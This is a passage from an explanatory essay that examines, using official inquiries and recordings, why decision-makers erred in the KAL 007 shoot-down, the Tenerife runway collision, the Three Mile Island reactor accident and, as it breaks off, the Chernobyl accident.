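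*Cannonballs and Missile Tests* (The Moscow Times, 2011) quotes another argument between two commanders on the released tapes. One wanted to hold off because the aircraft might be civilian. "What civilian?" the other replied. "It flew over Kamchatka!" But a lost airliner could fly over Kamchatka as easily as a spy plane could. In 1978, Soviet fighters had forced down another Korean airliner that strayed over Karelia, in the north-west of the country.

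### The border as a deadline

The airliner covered about seven nautical miles a minute, so it needed only about ten minutes to cross the southern end of Sakhalin. When it reached the other side, the people in the command centres would be unharmed, but the airliner would be back in international airspace, where they had already been unwilling to shoot.

The Soviets used those ten minutes poorly. At 18:14 Kornukov had told Gerasimenko that he would give the order to fire in a minute and a half. At 18:15 one ground station had to hand control of the fighters to another because of gaps in radar coverage. The exchange about lights and the warning burst followed. At about 18:20 the airliner began to climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet and slowed, and Osipovich overshot it. He complained that the order to fire should have come earlier, since he was now level with the target.

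The crew had asked Tokyo for a higher altitude at 18:15, before the warning shots, and Tokyo had just approved it when they climbed. The Soviets took the climb as evasion, which strengthened their belief that they were chasing an RC-135. At about 18:23 Kornukov shouted, "He is already getting out into neutral waters!" and complained that his men were wasting time. Ground control told Osipovich to use his cannon, but he dropped back and used missiles instead. He launched two at about 18:25:30, and the first exploded near the airliner's tail half a minute later. ICAO concluded that time had become the most important factor in the command centres, and that they had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft even though some doubt remained.

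The Soviet commanders may have missed their own deadline, because the airliner may already have left Soviet airspace when the missiles hit it. ICAO could not determine whether it had. Oberg plotted its position from a separate Russian report based on ground radar and found that it had left at least half a minute earlier. If he is right, the commanders broke the restriction they had observed at 18:09.

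### Which checks could have told the difference?

The Soviet side did make some checks, but most of them could not distinguish an airliner from a reconnaissance aircraft.

| Check | What happened | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet IFF query | Osipovich's fighter sent one shortly after 18:12 and got no reply | That the target was probably not Soviet, since foreign aircraft could not answer |
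| Number of jet trails | Kornukov asked for a count | Nothing useful, because both types have four engines |
| Lights | Osipovich reported them on at least twice | That the target was not trying to hide |
| Close inspection | The fighter stayed mostly 8 to 12 kilometres away | The 747's much larger size and its two rows of windows |
| Civilian radar | Civil controllers said that they expected no flights but, according to Oberg, did not check their screens | A reply from the airliner's transponder |
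| Radio call | Nobody made one on the distress frequency or any other | Possibly the crew's own answer |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013) says that the Soviets tried to contact the airliner on the emergency frequency. ICAO, which had the Soviet tapes, found no such attempt and is the better authority. It concluded that the interception did not comply with its standards for civil aircraft, which it has since revised. Osipovich told the newspaper Izvestia in 1991 that he would have lost contact with his controllers if he had retuned his radio. That explains why he did not use the emergency frequency, but not why the ground stations did not use it.

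Osipovich's cannon fire and flashing lights were probably useless as warnings, and the crew apparently noticed neither. He said his cannon held only armour-piercing rounds, which do not glow in the dark, but Russian officials told ICAO that every fourth or fifth round was normally a tracer, which does glow. ICAO could not work out how far he was from the airliner when he gave either warning.

Osipovich's account of what he saw has changed. In 1991 he said he could not identify the type of aircraft, because Soviet pilots did not study foreign civilian planes, and had no idea it carried passengers. In a 1996 New York Times interview, which ACIG reprints in part, he said he had flown within 200 metres, seen the two rows of windows and known it was a civilian type. "I did not tell the ground that it was a Boeing-type plane," he said. "They did not ask me." The second account is doubtful, because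 his controller did ask about the type and the transcripts suggest he never came closer than about 4.5 kilometres. It may still be partly true, since he drew level with the target at 18:22 and nobody recorded the distance. He also said in 1996 that recognising the plane as a civilian type made no difference to him, because a civilian aircraft is easy to convert for military use.

### What an escape would have cost

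The commanders had reasons to fear letting this intruder escape. The Sakhalin command knew that fighters had already failed to catch it over Kamchatka, and was expecting a missile test that an American aircraft might have come to watch. Osipovich told Izvestia that 1983 had been a difficult year for interceptor pilots in the Far East because American military aircraft had entered Soviet airspace many times. In *Radar Outage Blamed for KAL 007 Disaster* (Deseret News), Oberg describes what he calls serious provocations by US Navy carrier aircraft that April, and says the Sakhalin forces were "itching to get back at the next intruder".

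How much Kornukov was thinking about his career can only be inferred, because on the tapes he talks about the border and the slowness of his subordinates. But the system did reward the shooting. Osipovich received a bonus of 200 roubles, a little less than a month's pay, and complained that the officer who first spotted the aircraft on radar got 400.

Rogers believed that an aircraft was about to attack the Vincennes, and if he had been right, waiting might have killed his crew. If the Soviet commanders had been right that flight 007 was an RC-135, waiting would have let a spy plane go home with whatever it had collected. This would have been embarrassing and perhaps damaging, but no Soviet life depended on it. Rogers also heard false reports that the aircraft was descending, while Kornukov's staff got a true report about the plane's lights, and one of them suggested eight minutes before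 the launch that it might be civilian. Checking would have meant risking the intruder's escape, which they were not willing to do.

### The spy-flight claim and the recorders

*The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992) reviews the Soviet archives and traces how the official story developed. Moscow first told Washington and Tokyo that an unidentified aircraft had ignored Soviet fighters and carried on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September the government acknowledged that an interceptor had halted the flight, but said that the pilots could not have known the aircraft was civilian and that American intelligence had planned the incident. The leadership may have believed this. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the military and the KGB told the Politburo in a classified memo that the flight was a carefully organised American provocation.

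In February 1984 ICAO's own Air Navigation Commission declined to endorse any explanation for the airliner's course. The flight data recorder later settled the matter. The aircraft had held its heading so precisely that only an autopilot could have been flying, and it had no serious navigation failure before the attack. It made none of the evasive dives that some Western writers had described. The voice recorder is weaker evidence because it covers only the last 33 minutes, but the crew's casual talk is hard to reconcile with their knowing that they were over a Soviet military zone.

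The American version was also wrong. Translations of intercepted Soviet communications had suggested as early as 1 September that the officers thought they were tracking an RC-135, but President Reagan said that no pilot could have mistaken the 747 for anything but an airliner. Benjamin Fischer, writing for the CIA's history centre in 1997, thought the charge should have been closer to "criminally negligent manslaughter, not premeditated murder". Jordan (1985), in *The Soviet Response to Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, a US Army thesis written without the tapes, had concluded that the Soviets might have known it was a commercial 747 and that their response went broadly to plan. The tapes show officers with unresolved doubts, working from bad radar data and shouting at one another, which supports neither conclusion well.

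Osipovich did not accept ICAO's findings. In 1996 he still insisted that the airliner had been spying and had carried no civilian passengers.

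## Why did the KLM captain at Tenerife take off without clearance?

On 27 March 1977, a KLM jumbo jet was due to fly 234 charter passengers from Tenerife to a neighbouring island. Its captain began his take-off without clearance, in low cloud, while a Pan American jumbo was taxiing towards him on the same runway. The collision killed all 248 people on the KLM aircraft and 335 of the 396 on the Pan American one.

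The voice and data recorders from both aircraft survived, as did the control tower's tape, so investigators could time most words and engine movements to a fraction of a second. The fullest account is the Spanish inquiry's report, *Accidente ocurrido el 27 de marzo de 1977*, published by Spain's air accident commission (CIAIAC). The US Federal Aviation Administration's study *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* gives much of it in English. Times here are GMT.

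### A diversion, a deadline and fog

The KLM and Pan Am flights were both heading for Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, when a bomb exploded in the terminal there. Traffic diverted to Los Rodeos on Tenerife, which had a single runway. KLM landed at 13:38 and Pan Am at 14:15. Parked aircraft soon filled the taxiway, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway.

Las Palmas airport reopened at 15:00, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The Pan Am crew had kept their passengers on board and could have left at once, but the KLM aircraft blocked their way. Two crew members climbed down, measured the gap and found it too narrow. They waited almost two hours while KLM's passengers came back from the terminal and its captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, took on 55,500 litres of fuel, far more than he needed for the 25-minute flight. The Spanish investigators supposed that he wanted to avoid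 refuelling at a crowded Las Palmas before flying home to Amsterdam.

The captain, Veldhuyzen van Zanten, had a reason to hurry. To keep tired crews from flying, the Dutch government had recently stopped captains from extending their crews' working day at their own discretion, and a captain who broke the limit could be prosecuted. The new limit was too complicated for crews to calculate in the cockpit. When he radioed his company, it told him that there seemed to be no problem if he left by a certain time, and that it would send a telex to Las Palmas if he risked going over. He therefore had a deadline but did not know exactly when it was.

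The weather was also getting worse. Visibility on the runway fell from between two and three kilometres at 16:50 to 300 metres at 17:02. The runway's centre-line lights were out of order, so crews needed better visibility to take off. Pan Am's captain put his own minimum at 800 metres.

The controller sent KLM to the far end of the runway to turn round, and Pan Am followed about three minutes behind with orders to leave by the third exit on its left. The Pan Am crew initially thought they had heard "first". When they asked again, the controller counted to three. But the third exit, C-3, had no sign and required a turn of 144 degrees, according to *Grootste vliegramp uit de geschiedenis op Tenerife*, a Dutch account of the disaster on aviacrash.nl. The next exit, C-4, was much easier for a jumbo, and the crew went past C-3 towards it. The Spanish investigators thought the crew should have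 checked which exit the controller meant. However, according to aviacrash.nl, the aircraft was level with C-3 only about half a minute before the collision, so it might not have cleared the runway in time even if it had turned there.

### The last seventy seconds

Sixty-eight seconds before the collision, at 17:05:41, Veldhuyzen van Zanten moved the throttles slightly forward with his aircraft lined up for take-off. His co-pilot, Klaas Meurs, told him to wait because they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain replied, "No, I know that. Go ahead, ask."

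A crew needs two permissions before taking off. A route clearance, also called the ATC clearance, sets the course and height to fly after take-off. A take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start its take-off run. Meurs combined the two in one radio call by saying that KLM was "now ready for takeoff" and was waiting for its ATC clearance. The controller gave only a route clearance, but it included the words "right turn after takeoff".

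The captain said "yes" just before the controller finished. Meurs began to read the clearance back, as crews must, and a second and a half later the captain released the brakes and said "Let's go". The aircraft was already rolling when Meurs ended his reply with "we are now at take-off". The tape is unclear, and he may have said "we are now, uh, taking off".

The controller took Meurs to mean that KLM was in position and waiting. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower's tape together, hardly any of them realised either that he was announcing a take-off. The controller said "Okay", paused for nearly two seconds, and added, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you." The Pan Am crew, worried by what they had heard, used the pause to say that they were still taxiing down the runway. Because the two transmissions overlapped on the same frequency, the KLM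 crew heard a squeal of about three seconds, and the only word from the tower that came through clearly was "Okay".

The controller then asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am agreed. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain had not caught the question, so Schreuder repeated it and named the Pan American. "Oh, yes," the captain said emphatically, and nobody raised the question again.

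That answer came 13 seconds before the collision. If the KLM aircraft was accelerating steadily, it had covered less than half the distance to the Pan Am plane, and hard braking might still have stopped it. Eight seconds later Meurs called the speed that commits a crew to take off. By then Pan Am's crew had seen the KLM aircraft coming and were trying to swerve off the runway. Veldhuyzen van Zanten pulled up so sharply that the aircraft's tail scraped the ground. The KLM aircraft was fully airborne and its nose cleared the Pan Am plane, but its main landing gear did not. The extra fuel had made it heavier and later fed the fire.

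### The Spanish and Dutch verdicts

The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), the official English text of the Spanish investigators' report, names four failings by the captain as the fundamental cause. The recordings support some of these better than others.

| The captain's failing, according to the Spanish inquiry | What the recordings support |
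|---|---|
| He took off without clearance | True, because the controller had given only a route clearance |
| He did not obey "stand by for take-off" | True, but the squeal covered the whole instruction, and he may not have made it out |
| He did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway | The squeal covered the first report too, but a second, indirect one came through 19 seconds before the collision |
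| He told the engineer emphatically that Pan Am had left the runway | True, and nothing he had heard gave him grounds for saying so |

On the second point, the Spanish investigators maintained that the blocked messages were still intelligible. An error in the first English translation made the third finding harsher than they intended. In that version, the captain failed to stop "on learning" that Pan Am was on the runway, as if he had understood the danger and carried on. The Spanish authorities corrected this to "when PANAM reported", according to a list of corrections headed *Editor's Notes*.

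The Dutch accepted the facts in the Spanish report but disputed its conclusions. They thought the Spanish had paid too little attention to the radio misunderstandings, especially the controller's part in them, and held their own public inquiry. The Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) published its comments with its final report. According to aviacrash.nl, the Dutch aviation authority argued that Meurs had implicitly asked for permission to take off when he said he was ready, so the crew could reasonably take the controller's answer as granting both clearances. The board considered this misunderstanding the main cause, though its ruling of 31 July 1979 left out the usual conclusion on cause and blame.

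The Dutch argument plausibly explains what the captain thought he had heard. The Spanish partly conceded this when they recommended that controllers keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leave time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. They also dismissed the controller's "Okay" as irrelevant because the aircraft had started its run six and a half seconds earlier. That dismissal was hasty, because the crew had another 25 seconds in which they could still have stopped, and the word must have sounded like confirmation.

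The captain was probably in a hurry and heard the permission he was waiting for. A misunderstanding does not explain why he moved the throttles before Meurs had asked for anything, or why he released the brakes while Meurs was still speaking. The throttle movement could have been an engine check, though Meurs reacted as if the captain meant to take off. Each inquiry mainly blamed the other country's staff, so the recordings are a better guide than either verdict. According to the encyclopedia article *Tenerife airport disaster*, KLM eventually accepted that its crew were responsible and agreed to pay compensation.

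### Weick's "vulnerable system"

The American organisational theorist Karl Weick argued in *The Vulnerable System* (1990) that the collision resulted from several processes that together let small errors multiply and spread. He thought people looking for a culprit overlooked how common these processes were.

First, events interrupted well-practised routines. Neither crew had planned to be at Los Rodeos, and the KLM captain had to turn a jumbo jet round on a runway 45 metres wide in poor visibility. Normally routine tasks now required much more thought.

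The parties also became more dependent on one another as the delay grew. Pan Am could not leave until KLM moved, and KLM could not take off until Pan Am was off the runway. The controller could not see either aircraft, and the crews could not see each other. Everyone shared one radio frequency, and only one person could usefully speak on it at a time. A vague phrase like "at take-off" would normally do no harm, because someone looking out of a window would see the aircraft moving.

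Weick's third process is the narrowing of attention under stress. The Spanish investigators had noticed this too, and thought the crew had fixed on the fog ahead and so took in less of what they heard. The captain had seemed "a little absent" during taxiing and asked about exits after Meurs had already acknowledged the instructions. The U.S. Air Line Pilots Association's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1977), quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, contrasted the flight engineer with the two pilots, who faced "heavy demands on their attention" as visibility worsened. The contrast fits the recording, in which the engineer was the one who picked up Pan Am's message.

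Messages become distorted as they pass up a hierarchy. Juniors soften their doubts, which makes the doubts easier for seniors to dismiss, so the most powerful person's reading of events prevails.

Weick worked from transcripts and reports of a single accident, so he could not measure anyone's stress or attention. The interruptions and the tight dependence are documented, but the stress is an inference. People who dealt with the KLM crew that afternoon found them calm and friendly, and the Spanish investigators suggested only that the crew might have been hiding some irritation.

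### Did rank silence the crew?

Veldhuyzen van Zanten was one of the airline's most prestigious pilots and its head of flight instruction. He had passed Meurs as fit to fly the 747, on which Meurs had only 95 hours. The Spanish investigators heard nothing abnormal between them on the recording, but suggested that a co-pilot in Meurs's position might not ask questions because he assumed his captain was always right.

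McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Human Factors: Tenerife Revisited* that Meurs, the co-pilot, knew the aircraft had no permission to take off and kept his suspicions to himself. They cited a linguistic analysis, reported by Weick, which found that he softened his requests by hedging them or phrasing them as questions. They also described this as his first flight as a co-pilot, which is hard to reconcile with his 9,200 flying hours.

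The recording only partly supports the idea that rank kept Meurs quiet. He had corrected the captain half a minute before the take-off began, and the captain had accepted the correction. According to aviacrash.nl, both pilots answered "yes" to the engineer's question, although the Spanish transcript attributes the reply to the captain alone. If the Dutch account is right, Meurs had made the same mistake about Pan Am as his captain and was not hiding a doubt.

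Rank better explains Schreuder's silence. He had 17,031 flying hours, more than the captain's 11,700, and he asked twice. But he asked a question, which the captain could answer with an opinion, and did not say that he had heard Pan Am promise to report when clear. After the captain's firm answer, pressing the point would have meant telling the airline's chief instructor, during the take-off, that he was wrong.

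The same pattern appears in other accidents. McCreary and colleagues cite an American safety board study of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, which attributed 17 of them to a co-pilot's failure to monitor and challenge the captain properly. The study covered only accidents, so it doesn't measure how often co-pilots stay silent on flights that end safely. Airlines have since trained crews to speak up, in programs called crew resource management.

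### Did the captain fall back on simulator habits?

Weick also proposed a more specific explanation, regression, which means falling back under stress on the habits learned first or practised most. Veldhuyzen van Zanten had been an instructor for more than ten years and, according to Aerohabitat, by then spent most of his working hours in KLM's simulators. In a simulator, the instructor usually plays the controller and gives the take-off clearance himself, and in many sessions the crew take off without using the radio at all. In Weick's explanation, the captain under pressure behaved as he did in the simulator, where there is no controller to wait for.

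The idea fits the early throttle movement and his haste in releasing the brakes. The Spanish investigators had mentioned the simulator work, but only in a list of possible influences that also included the effect of the aircraft's electrical current on the mind. They left the simulator work out of their conclusions.

The theory that the captain regressed to a simulator habit is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When Meurs reminded him about the clearance, the captain said he knew, told him to ask for it and waited for the answer, so he had not forgotten that a controller was involved. At most, a simulator habit might have made one clearance feel like enough. It was also not the habit he learned first, since he had held a commercial licence since 1950 and flown real routes for years before he became an instructor. Haste and an ambiguous message explain the same behaviour without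 it. The case for regression here rests on one flight, and a proper test would compare how often instructors and ordinary captains start a take-off without clearance.

### What waiting would have cost

Asking the tower "Are we cleared for take-off?" would have taken a few seconds, and waiting for Pan Am to leave the runway might have taken another minute or two. Visibility on the runway was back up to one kilometre at 17:10, about three minutes after the collision, so a short delay would probably have had no downside for the captain.

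A longer wait might have used up the crew's remaining working hours, and by 17:25 visibility was down to 300 metres again. If the crew had run out of hours, they and their passengers would have had to spend the night on Tenerife, which would have disrupted KLM's schedule and upset some customers. By contrast, Captain Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited, and the Soviet commanders thought waiting would let a spy plane escape.

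Veldhuyzen van Zanten seems to have believed that he had permission to take off and that the runway was empty. His hurry probably made him check those beliefs less carefully. There is no sign that he weighed the risk of a collision against having to spend the night in a hotel.

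## Why did the Three Mile Island operators cut back emergency cooling?

The operators of Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, cut back emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water, because their instruments seemed to show that it had too much. They were following their training when they made the decisive mistake, unlike the KLM captain at Tenerife. The main inquiry was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission.

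### How the reactor worked

Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core, where the uranium fuel heated it, and on to the steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water. That second supply boiled, and its steam drove the turbine. The water that cooled the core had to stay liquid, because steam cools the fuel much less well, so the plant kept it at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

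A tank called the pressuriser controls this pressure. A pipe connects it to the loop, and it normally holds water with a cushion of steam above. Steam compresses easily, so the cushion absorbs the change when water elsewhere in the loop expands or shrinks. If water fills the tank, which operators call "going solid", the pressure becomes hard to control and may damage the system. A relief valve at the top opens when the pressure gets too high, and operators can close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve sticks open.

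A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the normal amount. If the cooling loop leaks, high-pressure injection pumps start automatically and force in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

### The first five minutes

Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Up to this point the equipment was working as designed. After 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open.

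Backup pumps for the steam generators also started, but closed valves on both lines blocked the water. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it took up the crew's attention when they had little to spare.

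The water level in the pressuriser began to rise 48 seconds into the accident, while the pressure was still falling. High-pressure injection started at about two minutes. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the controls, shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history written for the American nuclear regulator, the shift foreman gave the order. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

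The Kemeny Commission found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency cooling running, even with the relief valve stuck open.

### Why the level rose as the water drained away

The control room had no gauge for the amount of water in the core. Operators inferred it from the water level in the pressuriser, which works for most leaks. When water runs out of a broken pipe, the pressuriser drains too, and its level and pressure fall together.

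When the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, however, steam escapes, the pressure above the water drops, and water from the rest of the loop moves into the tank to take the steam's place. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that the hot water in the reactor began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed still more water into the pressuriser. Much the same thing happens when someone opens a shaken bottle of fizzy drink and the drink rises up the neck, although the amount of liquid hasn't increased.

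The crew took the high level as proof that the reactor had plenty of water, and even drained some off. They could have worked out that the water was boiling from the loop's temperature and pressure, both displayed in the control room, but no instrument combined the two readings. The operators knew that water's boiling point depends on its pressure, but they had never had specific training in the dangers of boiling in the reactor.

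### Two hours of other signs

| Time | Sign of a leak | What the crew did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| From the first minutes | The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, reaching a recorded 285°F | Took it for heat left over from the valve's normal opening |
| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | Later stopped the sump pumps, because they did not know where the water came from |
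| About 4:20 | Neutron counts in the core were higher than normal, because steam was displacing water | Did not recognise what this meant |
| About 4:20 onwards | Temperature and pressure climbed in the reactor building | Turned on coolers and fans |
| Shortly after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | Shut down all four by 5:41 to protect them |

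The core lost its last adequate cooling when the operators shut down the coolant pumps, which had been driving enough water and steam through it to prevent overheating. The steam then rose to the top of the reactor vessel, the water settled, and the top of the fuel was uncovered by about 6:15. Walker writes that the crew could have prevented this in the first hundred minutes by closing the valve, leaving the injection on or keeping the coolant pumps running.

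Much of this looks like scenario fulfilment. The crew believed that the relief valve was shut and the system too full, and they explained the hot drain pipe in a way that fit that belief. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, expected the pipe to stay hot for a while because the valve had opened. That was reasonable at first but less so as the minutes passed.

The pipe was also an unreliable warning because it had been hot for weeks. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. The pipe had been well above 130°F, but nobody had closed the block valve. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which uses the accident as a historical parallel, argues that improvised workarounds had become standard practice and left the operators unable to recognise what was happening. That argument fits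 the hot pipe well, but not the cut in cooling water, where the crew were doing what their instructors had taught them.

Someone finally closed the block valve at 6:22. Walker credits Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift and reasoned that closing it could do no harm. The Kemeny Commission did not settle who deserved the credit, because a representative of the reactor's supplier had also asked about the valve by telephone, and Frederick gave two different accounts. If it was Mehler, coming to the problem fresh probably helped him, but the plant's superintendent of technical support, who had arrived at 4:45, was as puzzled as everyone else.

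More than a third of the coolant had escaped by then, and the crew did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour. In 1979 the commission cited an estimate that at most a few tons of fuel had melted, but researchers later discovered that about half the core had. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The commission projected 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, so there may well be none. It estimated the accident's cost at one to two billion dollars.

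### The control room

The lamp that misled the crew about the relief valve had been installed because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. It was lit while electric power was holding the valve open and went out when the power stopped, so a dark lamp did not prove that the valve had closed. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping water would have been a better guide, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels, and nobody went to look at it.

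More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the other operator, Craig Faust, told the commission. The control room's designers had recognised this danger but never resolved it. One supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and jammed at one point. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the company changed nothing.

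The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired specialists in designing equipment for human use to study the control room. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, built a full-size model from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions during the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels to make up for poor or missing ones. The researchers also compared the room with those at two plants of the same period, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, whose designers had paid more attention to the operator. Those rooms worked better, which shows that a better design was possible in the 1970s.

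### The warnings that never arrived

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose, the pressure fell, and the crew stopped the injection, as the Three Mile Island crew would 18 months later. The Davis-Besse crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power and suffered no serious damage.

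Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what the operators should have done. Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, thought this was dangerous. On 9 February 1978, 13 months before the accident, Dunn (1978) warned in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* that if the reactor had been at full power with more heavily used fuel, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same mistake would have uncovered the core.

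Dunn proposed that operators stop the injection only if the low-pressure pumps had for ten minutes been supplying more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or if the pressure was back to normal and the temperature was no higher than normal. A high pressuriser level alone would not have justified stopping. Neither condition held at Three Mile Island, so the rule would have required the crew to leave the pumps on. The supplier sent out no new instructions, and the industry adopted such rules only after the accident.

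Several other warnings went the same way:

- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April. The supplier took nine months to reply and did not pass the concern on to its customers.
- Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the supplier had not told its customers about them.

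Dunn wrote his memo before the accident, so it is good evidence that the accident was foreseeable, though hindsight may exaggerate how much the memo stood out among the supplier's other paperwork. Regulators and manufacturers were also preoccupied with the sudden break of a huge pipe, in which automatic equipment has to act before people can. Small leaks develop slowly and leave more to the operators. A federal study had found in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large ones. Based on its figures, the Kemeny Commission thought an accident like this one was to be expected by the time American reactors had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation.

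### Operator error or bad training?

Other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade body, still gives a similar account in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, which describes the accident as a combination of equipment failure and operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition.

The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it did not think this explained very much. Given the poor training, confusing procedures, ignored warnings and badly designed control room, it was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The sociologist Charles Perrow later described a similar idea as a "normal accident". Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" and said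 they fully agreed with the commission, although it also found that the crew had made improper decisions and disregarded other indications.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the crew more strongly in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He says Babcock & Wilcox drilled operators so hard in keeping the pressuriser from filling that a candidate who broke the rule would fail its certification exam. The rule was right for a leak lower in the system, but the company had not understood what a leak at the top would do. He compares the operators to drivers who learn on a simulator that rewards steering the wrong way on ice, then get blamed for doing the same on a real road.

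His best evidence is that the mistake happened twice. All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse accepted the decision to stop the injection, and he counts about a dozen people at the two plants who did the same and thought it was right. This is a correlated error, the same mistake made by several people because they share training, so one crew's fatigue or panic is an unlikely explanation for the cut. Internal correspondence at Babcock & Wilcox also supports him. When a colleague raised concerns after Davis-Besse, an engineer there replied that the operators had responded correctly for their training. The engineer also assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak.

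Derivan also believes the official investigators understood this but chose not to say so, to stay out of a lawsuit between the plant's owner and the supplier and to avoid raising doubts about other reactors. He offers no direct evidence, and the Kemeny Commission published much of what he says it avoided. It reported that the supplier's simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, and that people at the supplier and the regulator had shared the operators' lack of understanding. Dunn's memo also shows that at least one manager at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger.

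Training explains why the operators cut emergency cooling in the first five minutes better than it explains their actions over the next two hours. Derivan accepts that they made errors later, but argues that nobody had prepared them for the state the plant was in by then. This is largely true. The crew were experienced, and Three Mile Island's candidates scored above the national average in licensing exams, but Walker notes that their courses favoured routine tasks and memorisation over solving unfamiliar problems. Simulators, the best way to practise diagnosis, took up only 5 per cent of training time.

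Yet Derivan's crew had much the same training and found the stuck valve in about 20 minutes, which suggests that a correct diagnosis was difficult but possible. The diagnosis was not enough to overcome the rule about the pressuriser. Derivan recalls that his crew were reluctant to turn the injection back on even after they understood why the level was so high.

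## What did the Chernobyl operators get wrong, and what could they not have known?

The Chernobyl operators broke a rule, whereas those at Three Mile Island did harm by following one. But the Chernobyl operators' instructions did not give the most important reason for the rule, and the reactor's emergency shutdown system had a fault that could briefly speed up the chain reaction.

In August 1986, Soviet scientists explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote a report the following week. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, blamed mainly the operators for the accident. The group revised this judgment in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which also reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. The more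 critical of these is by a commission that Nikolai Shteynberg led for the Soviet nuclear regulator.

### Steam, xenon and control rods

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in a reactor, the nucleus releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next round, the reactivity is (k − 1)/k. Power is steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators normally have time to respond to changes because a small fraction of the neutrons, written β, emerges late. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second.

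Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor in which graphite slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Water flows through about 1,660 tubes of fuel to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer, so reactivity rises when more of the water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient ("voids" are steam bubbles). More power makes more steam, which raises the power further. Fuel also absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which lowers reactivity. Near full power this fuel effect was stronger than the steam effect, but according to INSAG-1, the steam effect was stronger below about a fifth of full power.

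The designers had underestimated the steam effect. They calculated that if the reactor lost its water, reactivity would rise by about 2β and then drop until the reaction stopped by itself. Later calculations, some made before the accident, gave a rise of about 5β.

The crew's immediate problem was xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It forms over several hours from iodine that fission leaves behind. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, the iodine keeps turning into xenon but fewer neutrons are there to destroy it. The xenon builds up, which is called xenon poisoning, and operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

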